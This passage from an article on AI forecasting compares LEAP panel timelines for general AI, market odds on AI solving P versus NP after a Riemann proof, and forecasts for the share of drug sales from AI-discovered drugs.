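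Most of LEAP's experts expect much slower change. In June 2026, their median forecast was that more than half of the panel would agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. This is a broader milestone than an AI researcher, and the panel may take years to agree, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. LEAP's experts have underestimated progress in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025. We can't tell from either record which group is right about research that is harder to check.

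### The remaining Millennium problems

In early December 2026, four of the seven Millennium problems still had no full solution: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills problem, whose mass gap half remained open. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a solution had been May 2052 for Yang–Mills and September 2072 for P versus NP. OpenAI proved the other half of the Yang–Mills problem within a year of that forecast.

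P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. He also thinks the market's 16% odds of a verified answer within 37 days are too high, and that its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low to make sense.

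Traders who had ignored the possibility for months apparently changed their minds within days. The Riemann proof is a good reason to expect more from AI on P versus NP, but it does not show that the two problems are equally hard. Because the market price moved so far on one piece of news, it is a poor guide to when P versus NP will be solved.

### Specialist systems in medicine

LEAP's panel also forecast what share of sales of recently approved drugs in the United States would come from drugs that AI helped discover. The experts' median forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. For 2040, superforecasters gave 45% and the public 15%. This was one of the few subjects on which the superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts.

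The low early figures may reflect the slow pace of drug approval rather than doubt about AI's ability to design drugs. Some respondents noted that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun the final phase of trials, so even a system that became the world's best drug designer in 2026 would have little effect on sales by 2030. Others thought that AI-discovered drugs did well in the first phase of trials but no better than usual in the second, which would be a limit of the designs themselves.
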